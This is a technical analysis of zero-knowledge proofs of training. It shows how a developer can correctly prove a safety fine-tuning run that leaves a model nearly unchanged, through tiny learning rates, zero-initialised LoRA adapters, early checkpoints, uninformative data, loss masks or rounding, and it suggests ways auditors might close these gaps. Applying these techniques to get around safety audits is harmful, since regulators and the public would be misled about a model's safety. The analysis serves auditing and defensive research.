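# Vacuous compliance with a cryptographically proved safety training procedure

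## Proofs of training and the gap between correct and effective

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model resulted from a particular training procedure. The developer can produce one without revealing the model's internals or its training data, and an outsider can check it without repeating the training. A regulator or a large customer might want such a proof as evidence of safety fine-tuning, the further training that developers give an existing model so that it declines harmful requests or handles them safely. But a developer can carry out a training procedure perfectly and still end up with nearly the same model it started with.

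In the simplest case, a developer proves that it ran 1,000 steps of safety fine-tuning with a learning rate of zero. The learning rate scales the change made to the model at each step. At every step, the developer's computers process harmful requests paired with good refusals, calculate how the model should change, multiply that change by zero and apply it. The proof is valid because all of the arithmetic is correct. But the model is unchanged, and it will answer every harmful request that it answered before.

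*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that gives the verifier the learning rate, the number of steps and the batch size (how many examples go into each step). An auditor should therefore catch a learning rate of zero. But seeing the number doesn't help much if the rate is 0.0000000001, because someone then has to decide how small is too small, and the proof doesn't set a threshold.

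### One training step

A language model consists of code and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns text into predictions of what comes next. Training changes the weights but not the code. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint.

To train, the developer needs a loss: a single number that grows as the model does worse on some examples. In supervised fine-tuning the examples are requests paired with the answers the developer would like to see. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write the loss as

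$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i m_{i+1}\,\log p_\theta(x_{i+1}\mid x_{\le i})$$

The $x_i$ are tokens (words or fragments of words), $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the next token. The mask $m$ is 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for tokens in the request, so the model learns to write only the answer.

The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Moving the other way lowers the loss, so a training step is:

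new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A weight of 0.80 with a gradient of 0.5 moves to 0.75 at a learning rate of 0.1, but only to 0.7999995 at a learning rate of 0.000001. Real runs mostly use optimisers such as AdamW, which replace the raw gradient with a running average rescaled for each weight, but the learning rate still multiplies the result.

Preference fine-tuning trains a model on judgements about which of several answers is better. As Liang and colleagues point out, the common methods only replace the loss with another one computed from the same model. The update step keeps its form, so a learning rate of zero still leaves the weights unchanged.

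Many developers don't update all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices whose product it adds on top:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 for that matrix has 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The adapter's $B$ matrix usually starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect before training, and training with a learning rate of zero leaves it that way.

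A training run's recipe is all the choices that define it: the starting checkpoint, the data, the loss, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps, the numerical precision, the seed (the number that determines random choices such as data order) and which saved checkpoint to release.

### What the auditor gets

An auditor with full access could do without most of the cryptography by using the data and the recipe to rerun some of the training and comparing the results. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) does this for a random sample of steps, but it requires the developer to open up the checkpoints and the training data. Developers have reasons to refuse, including the value of the weights. Trained models can also memorise and leak sensitive examples, and Liang and colleagues note that this gives institutions a reason to withhold both weights and data. Garg and colleagues imagine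 a lender accused of skipping measures meant to keep its credit model's decisions fair. The lender wants to show that it followed the specification without handing over the model.

Commitments make this possible. A commitment is a short value, something like a sealed envelope, that binds a party to some data or weights without showing them. The developer publishes one for the dataset and one for the finished weights, then proves that the weights behind the second result from running the stated algorithm on the data behind the first. The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which has three properties:

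- Completeness: an honest developer with a true statement gets accepted.
- Soundness: a developer with a false statement gets accepted only with negligible probability, whatever feasible trick they try.
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns that the statement is true and learns nothing else about the secret data.

Soundness and completeness do not rule out the zero-learning-rate run. The developer's statement is true, because the committed weights do result from 1,000 steps at a rate of zero. Soundness only guards against false statements, so it does not prevent this. Completeness helps the developer, since it guarantees that the verifier will accept the proof.

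A real system has the same feature. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved LoRA fine-tuning steps on models of up to 13 billion weights. They bound the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong computation by

$$\frac{m \cdot d_{\max}}{|\mathbb{F}|} + \frac{C}{|\mathbb{F}|} + \varepsilon_{\text{binding}}$$

where $m$ and $d_{\max}$ describe the size of the algebraic checks, $C$ counts the values that the prover looks up in tables, $|\mathbb{F}|$ is about $2^{254}$, and the last term is the chance of breaking a commitment. The whole thing is tiny. The learning rate appears nowhere in it. In the protocol the learning rate is just an input, listed next to the frozen model, the initial adapter matrices and the dataset, with no stated minimum. Liao and colleagues report no run at a rate of zero, so it is an inference that one would verify. It seems a fairly safe one, since multiplying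 by zero is about the easiest case of the arithmetic they prove.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two fields meet, distinguish doubt about whether a given program produced an output from doubt about whether the program reflects what people wanted. Cryptography addresses the first doubt. In their example about data, software can establish that a report of rain in New York came from a particular website, but this doesn't establish that it is raining.

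For some kinds of training, this gap hardly matters. Differential privacy limits what a model can leak about any one person in its training data, and this limit follows mathematically from the training procedure. If the trainer clips each example's gradient and adds the declared noise, the guarantee holds whatever the finished model looks like. Garg and colleagues give this as one reason to prove the procedure and not just the model's accuracy. Safety fine-tuning has no comparable theorem. Training on refusals usually makes a model refuse more, but this is an empirical regularity that depends on the training recipe.

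### Why prove the fine-tuning stage

Proving that a model was trained correctly is slow. Garg and colleagues tested logistic regression, a very simple model, on a 4-gigabyte dataset. Training took about one second, while the main proving phase took 518 seconds, on top of 3,690 seconds of checks on the data. Kaizen, a 2024 system for neural networks, needs 882 seconds for each training iteration of an image classifier with 10 million weights, according to a comparison by Liang and colleagues. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how Kaizen proves each iteration separately and then combines the proofs recursively into a single short one. The auditor therefore has only one short proof to check, but the developer must still prove every iteration, each of which adds a pass through the model, a gradient and an update to the computation.

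Language models are hundreds of times larger than that classifier, and their initial training takes far more steps than fine-tuning, so current techniques cannot prove all of it. Fine-tuning with LoRA is a much better target. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, see it as the obvious place to begin, since training updates only the small adapter and leaves the base model frozen.

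Liao and colleagues needed 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, with a single training example per step, and under 4 seconds to check the proof. Producing the commitments took a further 156 to 554 seconds. At these proving speeds, 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours on one GPU, excluding the commitments, and longer with realistic batch sizes. Xia and colleagues estimate that the proving alone is about a thousand times slower than the training step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for another system on two to four GPUs, though the settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

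Proving a short fine-tuning run is conceivable, though it would take a lot of computation. Each training step adds to that computation, which gives even an honest developer a reason to keep the run short. This last point is an inference, not a published finding.

### Vacuous compliance

Vacuous compliance occurs when a developer runs a permitted recipe correctly and proves it correctly, but the recipe has little effect on the behaviour it is meant to change. This is possible only when the rules leave the developer some freedom. If a standard required a learning rate of 0.0001, a developer who used zero and claimed to comply would be making a false claim, and the proof would fail.

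These systems are good at catching false claims. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, verification fails if the provider swaps in a training example that the rules exclude, skips or reorders updates, changes the learning rate or other settings, or exceeds a data quota. Xia and colleagues also detected false claims in their replay experiments, without zero-knowledge proofs. They fine-tuned a model of 7 billion weights for 100 steps and falsified the log at step 35 to give the size of the weight update as zero. The auditor's software recomputed that step, got about 0.085, and rejected the run. A targeted check also caught a skipped update at step 51.

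The zero at step 35 failed the audit because the declared recipe should have produced a different value. If the recipe had declared a learning rate of zero, the recomputation would also have given zero and matched the record, and the step would have passed. This follows from how the audit works, though the experiment didn't test it. Xia and colleagues write that a successful audit does not establish the quality of the final model.

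Other developers tell the auditor nothing false, but their training recipe is weak. For example, a team might copy its learning rate from a paper about a much smaller model, train on a few hundred refusals it already had, and never notice that the model barely changed.

Or suppose a team tries twenty recipes in private and finds that the effective ones make the model less useful to paying customers. It then deliberately submits a weak recipe, the one that changed the model least. Everything this team tells the auditor is also true.

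The proof can't distinguish these two teams. If they use the same recipe, data and seed, they get the same weights and prove the same statement, and their proofs follow the same probability distribution. Because the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals only that the statement is true, and the statement doesn't mention motive. An auditor who cares about motive would have to look at the team's emails or the other nineteen runs. Motive makes no difference to how the model affects people, because the model is the same either way.

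Cryptographers have mostly not tried to cover the deliberate case, at least for data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes an authenticated dataset, one that the developer can't craft or replace at will, and describes this as the normal assumption in work on proofs of training. A developer who freely chooses the committed data falls outside its threat model. The assumption is reasonable for defining a cryptographic problem, but an auditor of safety fine-tuning can't rely on it because the developer usually picks the data. Even an authenticated dataset can match its description exactly and still teach the model very little.

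No published study seems to have proved that a deliberately weak safety recipe was followed and then measured the resulting model. Cryptographers have built the proofs, and other researchers have measured which recipes change a model's behaviour, so the case has to rest on both lines of work. The main ways to get a weak result are to take too few training steps or make them too small, release an early checkpoint, use weak or narrow data, or train surface refusals, where the model learns a stock opening phrase and little else.

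## What the proved statement fixes and what it leaves to the developer

Whether a developer can take any of these routes depends on exactly what the proof covers. Garg and colleagues gave proofs of training a formal definition. It starts from a public learning algorithm $C$, which turns data and randomness into a model:

$$\text{model} = C(\text{data}, \text{rand})$$

Here "rand" stands for the random choices in the run, such as the order of the examples. A proof of training for $C$ consists of three functions:

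- $\text{Commit}(\text{data}, \text{rand})$ outputs $\sigma$, a commitment to the data and the randomness.
- $\text{Prove}(\text{data}, \text{rand})$ outputs the model, a commitment $\sigma'$ to the model, and a proof $\pi$.
- $\text{Verify}(\sigma, \sigma', \pi)$ outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject.

$C$ isn't an input to Verify because both sides know it before they start.

Correctness is another name for completeness. For soundness, suppose the developer has committed to some data and randomness, and then uses any feasible method to produce a model of its own, $\text{model}^*$, with a matching commitment and proof. Soundness requires that

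$$\Pr\left[\text{Verify}(\sigma, \sigma'^{*}, \pi^{*}) = 1 \ \text{ and }\ \text{model}^{*} \neq C(\text{data}, \text{rand})\right] = \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the cryptography and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $\lambda$. Zero knowledge requires a simulator, a program that knows neither the data nor the model, whose output nobody can feasibly tell apart from the real $\sigma$, $\sigma'$ and $\pi$.

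### Soundness is relative to the algorithm

The soundness condition concerns only whether the developer's model matches $C(\text{data}, \text{rand})$. In the run with a learning rate of zero, $C$ outputs the starting weights, $w_0$, for any data and seed, so soundness guarantees that the verifier rejects every other model. If the developer had secretly trained a much safer model and tried to attach this certificate to it, the verifier would reject that model too.

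The definition would apply equally to an algorithm that ignored the data and immediately returned $w_0$, because it has no condition that compares the output with the starting weights, or the loss after training with the loss before. This is an inference from the definition.

Requiring the developer to do as much computation as real training wouldn't prevent vacuous compliance either. Garg and colleagues contrast their definition with an older one, proof of learning, which aims to make forging a proof take at least that much computation. A run with a learning rate of zero meets that standard too, because the developer computes every gradient in full before multiplying it by zero.

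The learning rate, the number of steps and the batch size are all part of $C$, so changing any of them gives a different algorithm. A rule such as "fine-tune the model on refusals and prove it" therefore allows many algorithms, and the developer picks one. In Garg and colleagues' scheme, the verifier sees which one, but can object only if the rule excludes it. A rule that sets only a maximum learning rate, perhaps to stop developers from damaging their models, allows any smaller one.

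The data are harder to judge because the auditor doesn't see them. The same simulator has to imitate the proof for every dataset without any information about it. The proof for a broad set of well-written refusals and the proof for a dataset of the same size that repeats one trivial refusal both look like the simulator's output, so the auditor can't feasibly tell them apart.

Garg and colleagues allow the verifier to ask for follow-up proofs that the committed dataset contains particular examples, or that the committed model produced a particular answer. These are separate proofs, and someone has to decide to require them.

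### When to stop

In the original definition, the number of steps is part of the public algorithm. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that doesn't require the developer to fix the number of iterations in advance. At the end of each iteration, the developer produces a commitment to the current weights and a proof that covers every iteration so far.

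Each training iteration produces a model with a valid proof, which is convenient because people rarely know beforehand how long a model needs to train. After a run of 1,000 iterations, the developer therefore has 1,000 models with valid proofs and can release any of them, including the first, which has had almost no training.

The auditor can't tell a short training run from a long one by the proof's size or checking time. A Kaizen proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, and Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that neither figure depends on the number of iterations. An auditor who cares about the length of the run needs the step count in the public statement and some idea of how many steps are enough.

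*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, an unreviewed preprint from 2025, fixes more of the training run. The developer writes a manifest, a public list of settings that includes the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the adapter size, the numerical precision and the budget of epochs (passes through the data) and batches. The developer also publishes a hash of the manifest, which ties the proof to those settings. A registry can record the hash before training starts, which stops the developer from rewriting the manifest afterwards. However, the developer can still try different settings in private and register the ones it prefers.

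Even here, the developer keeps some choice over when to stop training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* holds out 5% of the examples in each category as a validation set in its experiments and uses it for early stopping, which means ending the run based on the validation results. The proof doesn't cover the validation batches, so a verifier could confirm that the released weights come from, say, step 400, but would have to trust the developer's explanation of why training ended there.

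### Where training starts

Fine-tuning with LoRA can fail in a way that, unlike a zero learning rate, doesn't show up in the list of settings. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of zkLoRA, gives enough detail to show how.

Write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix $W' = W + BA$. By the chain rule, the gradients for the two small matrices are

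$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = G A^{\top} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = B^{\top} G$$

Each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor. Usually $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so at the first step $A$'s gradient is zero and only $B$ changes. After that, both matrices can learn.

If both matrices start at zero, both gradients are zero, so neither matrix changes at the first step. The same happens at every later step. The model therefore stays the same throughout the run, even with an ordinary learning rate and excellent refusals in the training data.

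The VeriLoRA protocol takes randomly initialised matrices as input. The developer commits to these matrices without revealing them, and no step proves that they are random, so a developer could apparently commit to two zero matrices and get a valid proof. This is an inference from the equations and the protocol, and Liao and colleagues report no such run.

The problem looks fixable. Garg and colleagues note that the verifier can generate the randomness so that a malicious developer can't choose it. For LoRA, the auditor could supply a seed, and the developer would prove that the initial matrices were generated from it. This would also stop a developer from trying many seeds and keeping the weakest run.

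The schemes differ in whether an auditor can tell which model the frozen weights belong to. Garg and colleagues assume public starting weights, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses a public starting model whose hash anyone can check. VeriLoRA keeps the pre-trained weights private and has the developer commit to them. This prevents the developer from swapping the weights midway, but the auditor can't tell from the commitment which model the developer started from.

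### Which examples the model sees

A commitment to a dataset doesn't guarantee that the developer trains on all of it. At each iteration of VeriLoRA, the developer samples a batch from the training set, runs it through the model, computes the gradients and updates the adapter. The protocol proves the last three operations but not the sampling, and the batches stay private. So it seems a developer could commit to 15,000 varied refusals and then train on the same one at every iteration.

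*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* closes this gap with a sampler that the verifier can check. The developer commits to the dataset with a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets the developer prove that an example belongs to the set without revealing the others. In public mode, both sides derive each batch from a shared seed, so the verifier can recompute which examples it contains. In private mode, the choice of examples stays hidden, and the developer proves only that every example came from the committed set.

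The system also has quotas for categories of data. For each epoch the developer proves that

$$\sum_{t \in \text{epoch}} M e_t \leq \gamma$$

where $e_t$ marks the examples used at step $t$, $M$ assigns examples to categories, and $\gamma$ is the list of limits. The sum counts how many examples the model saw from each category.

The inequality only sets maximums. If the limit for refusals of weapons requests is 5,000, a training run with none still passes. The abstract reports "zero violations" of the quotas, but a run with no safety data could also have had zero violations. The experiments use the quotas to cap safety examples. The training mixture includes 15,000 refusals and similar items, and the stated purpose is to test whether quotas can enforce "upper bounds on safety-sensitive sampling rates".

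Maximums on other categories can indirectly set a minimum for safety data. Suppose the manifest requires exactly 100,000 examples per epoch, every example belongs to one category, and the limits for everything except safety add up to 90,000. Then at least 10,000 examples must be safety data. A standard could also set a minimum directly by reversing the inequality. The preprint allows extra linear constraints, and a minimum is one, so this should need no new cryptography. Auditors can also request a category's count without seeing which examples were in it.

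The counts still depend on how the examples are labeled. Each entry in the Merkle tree combines an example with its metadata, including the tags that place it in a category. The proof shows that the model trained on a given number of examples tagged "safety", but someone has to read those examples or test the model to determine whether they deserve the tag.

### Proving the dataset without the training

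*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) leaves most of the training computation out of its proofs. Its example is a hospital that wants answers to come from a model trained on its own approved records. The hospital signs a description of the dataset, a provider fine-tunes a model, and each answer comes with a proof that links it to the signed description. These proofs take under a second to generate, according to the preprint's own unreviewed figure, partly because the method avoids proving each training step.

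For each layer, the provider computes the change in the weights, $\Delta W = W - W_0$. It then derives a vector $v$ by hashing secret values tied to the signed description, and calculates the inner product

$$B = \langle \Delta W, v \rangle$$

(This $B$ is a single number, unrelated to the LoRA matrix.) The four parts of the proof establish that the signature is valid, that the provider computed $B$ correctly, that $\Delta W$ is the difference between the two sets of weights, and that the proof belongs to this question and answer.

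Suppose the provider never trains the model. Then $W = W_0$, so $\Delta W = 0$ and $B = 0$. All four parts still hold, because the subtraction and the inner product are correct and the signature and the link to the question are unaffected.

The four relations would also hold if the provider had trained on entirely different data, because an inner product exists for any $\Delta W$. Namazi and colleagues claim that a valid proof implies that the approved dataset influenced the model. That is hard to derive from these relations, because none of them connects the change in the weights to the contents of the data. The provider also chooses the learning rate, batches, epochs and optimiser, and the proof checks none of them. For safety fine-tuning, such a proof would usefully show that a respected body had approved a dataset, but not whether the model learned anything from it.

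### Coverage by parameter

The table compares the original definition, as applied to logistic regression, with the three systems for language models. "Committed" means the value is hidden but the developer can't change it later. "Hard-coded" means the protocol allows only one option.

| Part of the recipe | Garg and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Namazi and colleagues |
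|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Public | Committed | Public | Committed |
| Dataset | Committed | Committed | Committed | Committed and signed |
| Examples used at each step | Committed, through the randomness | Not covered | Public, or hidden with proof of membership | Not covered |
| Loss and optimiser | Hard-coded | Hard-coded | Public | Not covered |
| Learning rate | Public | Public, by implication | Public | Not covered |
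| Number of steps | Public | Public, by implication | Public | Not covered |
| Seed or random initial values | Committed, or chosen by the verifier | Committed, but not shown to be random | Public or hidden, depending on the sampler | Not covered |
| Numerical precision | Hard-coded | Hard-coded | Public | Not covered |
| Reason for stopping | Hard-coded: the steps run out | Hard-coded: the steps run out | Not covered when validation results decide | Not covered |

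The VeriLoRA entries for the learning rate and the number of steps involve some interpretation. Liao and colleagues list the learning rate as an input but not among the things that stay private, which suggests that the verifier sees it. The developer hands over proofs for every iteration, so the verifier can presumably count the steps.

"Public" in this table means only that an auditor can read the value. None of the four schemes requires a minimum learning rate or number of steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* has the most complete coverage, but a developer could still write a weak recipe into its manifest and prove that they followed it. Its proofs also allow small numerical deviations from the exact calculation, which matters when the updates are very small.

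### What each step costs

A standard could require long runs on plenty of data, but every additional example costs money to prove. Some of this cost comes from the arithmetic alone, because cryptographic proofs use whole numbers in a finite field instead of the floating-point numbers that processors handle quickly. Garg and colleagues found that moving their one-second training run into such a field lengthened it to 11.5 seconds, even before any proving.

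Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per iteration for a batch of only 16 images, or about 56 seconds per image. At that rate, 1,000 iterations would take more than ten days.

Liao and colleagues measured VeriLoRA's proving times on one A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. For the model with 3 billion weights, a training step takes 122 seconds to prove and 0.89 seconds to run without a proof, a factor of about 137. Adding the 156 seconds spent on commitments raises the factor to about 310. Both factors are smaller than the slowdown of roughly three orders of magnitude that Liao and colleagues describe.

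At VeriLoRA's speeds, one pass through 15,000 safety examples, the number in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, would take 21 to 43 days on one A100, depending on the model. This estimate assumes the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, and it excludes the time needed for the commitments. Using more processors would shorten the run but wouldn't reduce its total cost.

The auditor's work grows too. Checking 15,000 single-example VeriLoRA steps would take 8 to 16 hours. Kaizen avoids this by merging the proofs as it goes.

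*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports far lower figures. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds with adapters of rank 8 and 16 and sequences of 2,048 tokens. If the paper's default batch of 64 examples applies to these timings, each example takes 0.26 to 0.49 seconds, and the same 15,000 examples would take one to two hours.

That differs from VeriLoRA's figure by a factor of several hundred, and extra hardware explains only a small part of the gap. The preprint's formula for proof size counts the adapter weights and the attention calculations, but it has no term for the frozen weights, which make up most of the model and which each example must also pass through. The preprint's figures are self-reported and unreviewed, so VeriLoRA's are the safer basis for planning.

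If VeriLoRA's numbers are about right, a developer acting in good faith can reduce proving costs in other ways besides shortening the training run. It can use a smaller adapter or attach adapters to fewer matrices (VeriLoRA's protocol trains them only for the value projections, one of several sets of matrices in each layer). It can also use shorter examples, because a one-sentence refusal costs less to prove than a page of careful explanation. Any of these choices could make the fine-tuning weaker. No study seems to have measured how strongly proving costs push developers toward these choices.

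Checking only a sample of the steps would make much longer training runs practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* considers auditors who verify 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps when many participants train a model together. With a 10% sample, an auditor has a 10% chance of catching a single falsified step and about an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty. Sampling would not stop a developer from using a weak recipe, though, because a developer who follows one faithfully falsifies no steps.

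## Mathematical analysis: how a correct run can leave a model nearly unchanged

An auditor who can read a recipe's settings can work out the farthest that the weights could have moved. In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. The straight-line distance from start to finish can't exceed the total length of the steps, so

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \|g_t\|$$

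where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_T$ are the weights before and after $T$ steps, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient. Many recipes also clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever its length exceeds a threshold $c$. The right-hand side is then at most $c$ times the sum of the learning rates, which the auditor can calculate without seeing a single gradient.

AdamW uses a different update for each weight:

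$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \eta_t \lambda \theta_t$$

Here $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of the squared gradient, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, a slow shrinking of every weight. If all the gradients became a thousand times smaller, the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink together and the step would stay the same. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which introduced the original version of this optimiser, concludes that each weight moves by at most about one learning rate per step.

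A step can sometimes exceed one learning rate. With the usual averaging settings, it can reach 3.2 learning rates when a weight's gradient has been zero until that moment (Kingma and Ba). *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) gives a ceiling of 7.3 learning rates for any sequence of gradients. Reaching that ceiling requires a gradient that keeps growing by 11% per step, so a long run won't stay near it. Most steps are shorter than one learning rate because gradients from different batches partly cancel. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) describes how the step shrinks when this noise between batches dominates the signal.

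Take a typical weight of 0.02 and a run of 100 steps, each one learning rate long and all in the same direction:

- At a learning rate of $10^{-9}$, the weight moves by $10^{-7}$, or 0.0005% of its size.
- At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, it moves by 0.001, or 5% of its size.

If the steps pointed in random directions, both figures would be about ten times smaller. At the higher rate, a weight decay of 0.05 shrinks the weight by only $10^{-6}$ over the whole run.

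*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) relates such distances to behaviour. It uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare a model's next-token predictions before and after an update. For small moves in a fixed direction, the divergence grows with the square of the distance. The two runs above differ 10,000-fold in distance, so their divergences would differ about 100-million-fold, if the approximation still holds at 5%. This last figure is derived from Shiromani's formula and is not a published result.

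### Small updates at a normal learning rate

Several other settings can shrink the update while the learning rate looks normal. The examples here are derived from the update rules, not taken from published experiments.

How far the weights move depends on the sum of the learning rates, so the schedule matters as much as the peak. Suppose a recipe has a peak of $10^{-5}$, reached by increasing the rate linearly over 100,000 steps, but the run stops after 100. The rate never gets above $10^{-8}$, and the sum is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ for 100 steps at the peak rate. A team could do this by accident if it copied a schedule from a much longer run.

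The constant $\epsilon$ is usually $10^{-8}$, which makes almost no difference to the update of a weight whose gradients are around $10^{-4}$. If the recipe sets $\epsilon$ to 1, the fraction in the AdamW update becomes roughly $10^{-4}$ instead of 1. A learning rate of $10^{-5}$ then produces steps of about $10^{-9}$, the same as in the weaker run above.

A tiny clipping threshold nearly stops plain gradient descent. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, 100 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ can move the full set of weights by at most $10^{-9}$. AdamW mostly undoes this by rescaling the clipped gradient, unless clipping pushes the gradients below $\epsilon$. For an adapter with 10 million weights and a threshold of $10^{-9}$, the root mean square gradient per weight is at most $3 \times 10^{-13}$. With $\epsilon$ at its usual value of $10^{-8}$, a typical step is then about 1/30,000 of the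 learning rate. An auditor therefore has to consider the clipping threshold and $\epsilon$ together.

The loss mask determines which tokens the model learns from. If it is zero for every token, the gradient is exactly zero and only weight decay changes the weights. A mask could also exclude everything except the final token of each answer, which marks the end of the text, in which case the weights would change but the model would learn only when to stop writing.

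Preference fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting checkpoint. Suppose training maximises the average score of the answers minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. A standard result gives the best possible model for this objective:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability the reference model gives to answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the answer's score, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Say the reference model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time, and a refusal scores 1 while anything else scores 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best model refuses 99.6% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ it refuses 2.7% of the time, and with $\beta = 10$ only 1.1%. More steps or a higher learning rate wouldn't help, because a model that almost never refuses is what this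 objective rewards.

### LoRA adapters that start at or near zero

If both LoRA matrices start at zero, neither can ever change, because each one's gradient contains the other as a factor. AdamW doesn't change this, since both of its running averages stay at zero and weight decay leaves a zero weight at zero. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) notes that "no learning occurs" from this starting point, and *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) assumes a non-zero starting matrix to rule this case out.

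An auditor might respond by requiring a proof that the matrices aren't zero. That isn't enough for plain gradient descent, which is the update rule that Liao and colleagues write into their protocol. Let $s_t$ be the sum of the two matrices' norms at step $t$, and let $G_t$ be the gradient for the full adapted matrix. Each small matrix's gradient is $G_t$ multiplied by the transpose of the other, so

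$$s_{t+1} \le (1 + \eta \|G_t\|)\, s_t$$

So small matrices can grow by only a small percentage of their own size at each step. Suppose the sum of their norms starts at $10^{-6}$, the learning rate is $10^{-4}$, and $\|G_t\|$ never exceeds 1. After 1,000 steps, the sum has grown by at most 10.5%. The norm of the product $BA$, which is the entire change to the model, is at most about $3 \times 10^{-13}$.

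This bound is a derivation, not a published finding, and it doesn't apply to Adam. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) points out that Adam, unlike plain gradient descent, normalises the size of the gradients. Under Adam, tiny matrices grow at the usual speed as long as their gradients stay well above $\epsilon$. For plain gradient descent, a standard would have to specify the scale of the random starting values as well as the seed.

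### Examples the model already answers as labelled

The data can also produce tiny gradients. At each position, a language model computes a score $z_j$ for every possible next token $j$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. If the training answer has token $y$ at that position, the loss is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

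Differentiating with respect to each score gives

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

which is the predicted probability minus the target: 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. If the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.999, that token's entry is −0.001 and the others add up to 0.001. If the model gives it only 0.01, the entry is −0.99. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is this list of differences multiplied by the sensitivity of the scores to the weights, so it shrinks along with the differences.

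A dataset of refusals can therefore be large, well written and almost useless, if the model already refuses those requests in nearly those words.

The model doesn't even need to be confident. Suppose a team has the starting model write the training answers and uses them unfiltered. At the starting weights, the average gradient is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta\big(-\log p_\theta(y)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = -\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

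where $y$ now ranges over whole answers. Individual batches still have non-zero gradients, but they cancel out on average. This is a textbook identity, and its application to safety data is an inference. If the team keeps only the refusals, the average is no longer zero for requests that the model sometimes answers, so the training can work. But for requests that the model always refuses, the filter removes nothing and the average is zero again.

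Under plain gradient descent, near-zero gradients barely change the weights. AdamW can still move them, because it turns small but consistent gradients into full-sized steps and small, noisy ones into a random drift. But if the training data also includes coding and chat examples with gradients a thousand times larger, those examples determine AdamW's running averages of the gradient and its square, and the safety examples contribute almost nothing to the update.

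### Updates lost to rounding

Computers round every weight to a number they can store, and a small enough update disappears in the rounding. Cryptographic proofs commonly use fixed-point numbers. With 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest increment is $2^{-16}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. The computer stores a weight of 0.02 as 1,311 of these increments. An update of $10^{-6}$ is 0.07 of an increment, so the result, 1,311.07, rounds back to 1,311. After 1,000 such updates in the same direction, exact arithmetic would have moved the weight by 0.001, but the stored weight hasn't moved, because each update was rounded away before the next one was added. With the 14 fractional digits that *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses by default, even an update of $10^{-5}$ would vanish if the weights were stored that way.

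Ordinary training can have the same problem. Many developers use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with the size of the number. Singh calculates that the gap next to a weight $w$ is between $|w|/256$ and $|w|/128$, so rounding always erases an update smaller than $|w|/512$. For a weight of 0.02, the gap is $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ and rounding erases anything below $6 \times 10^{-5}$. The stronger run in the worked example, with steps of $10^{-5}$, changes the weight by 5% in exact arithmetic but not at all in pure bf16.

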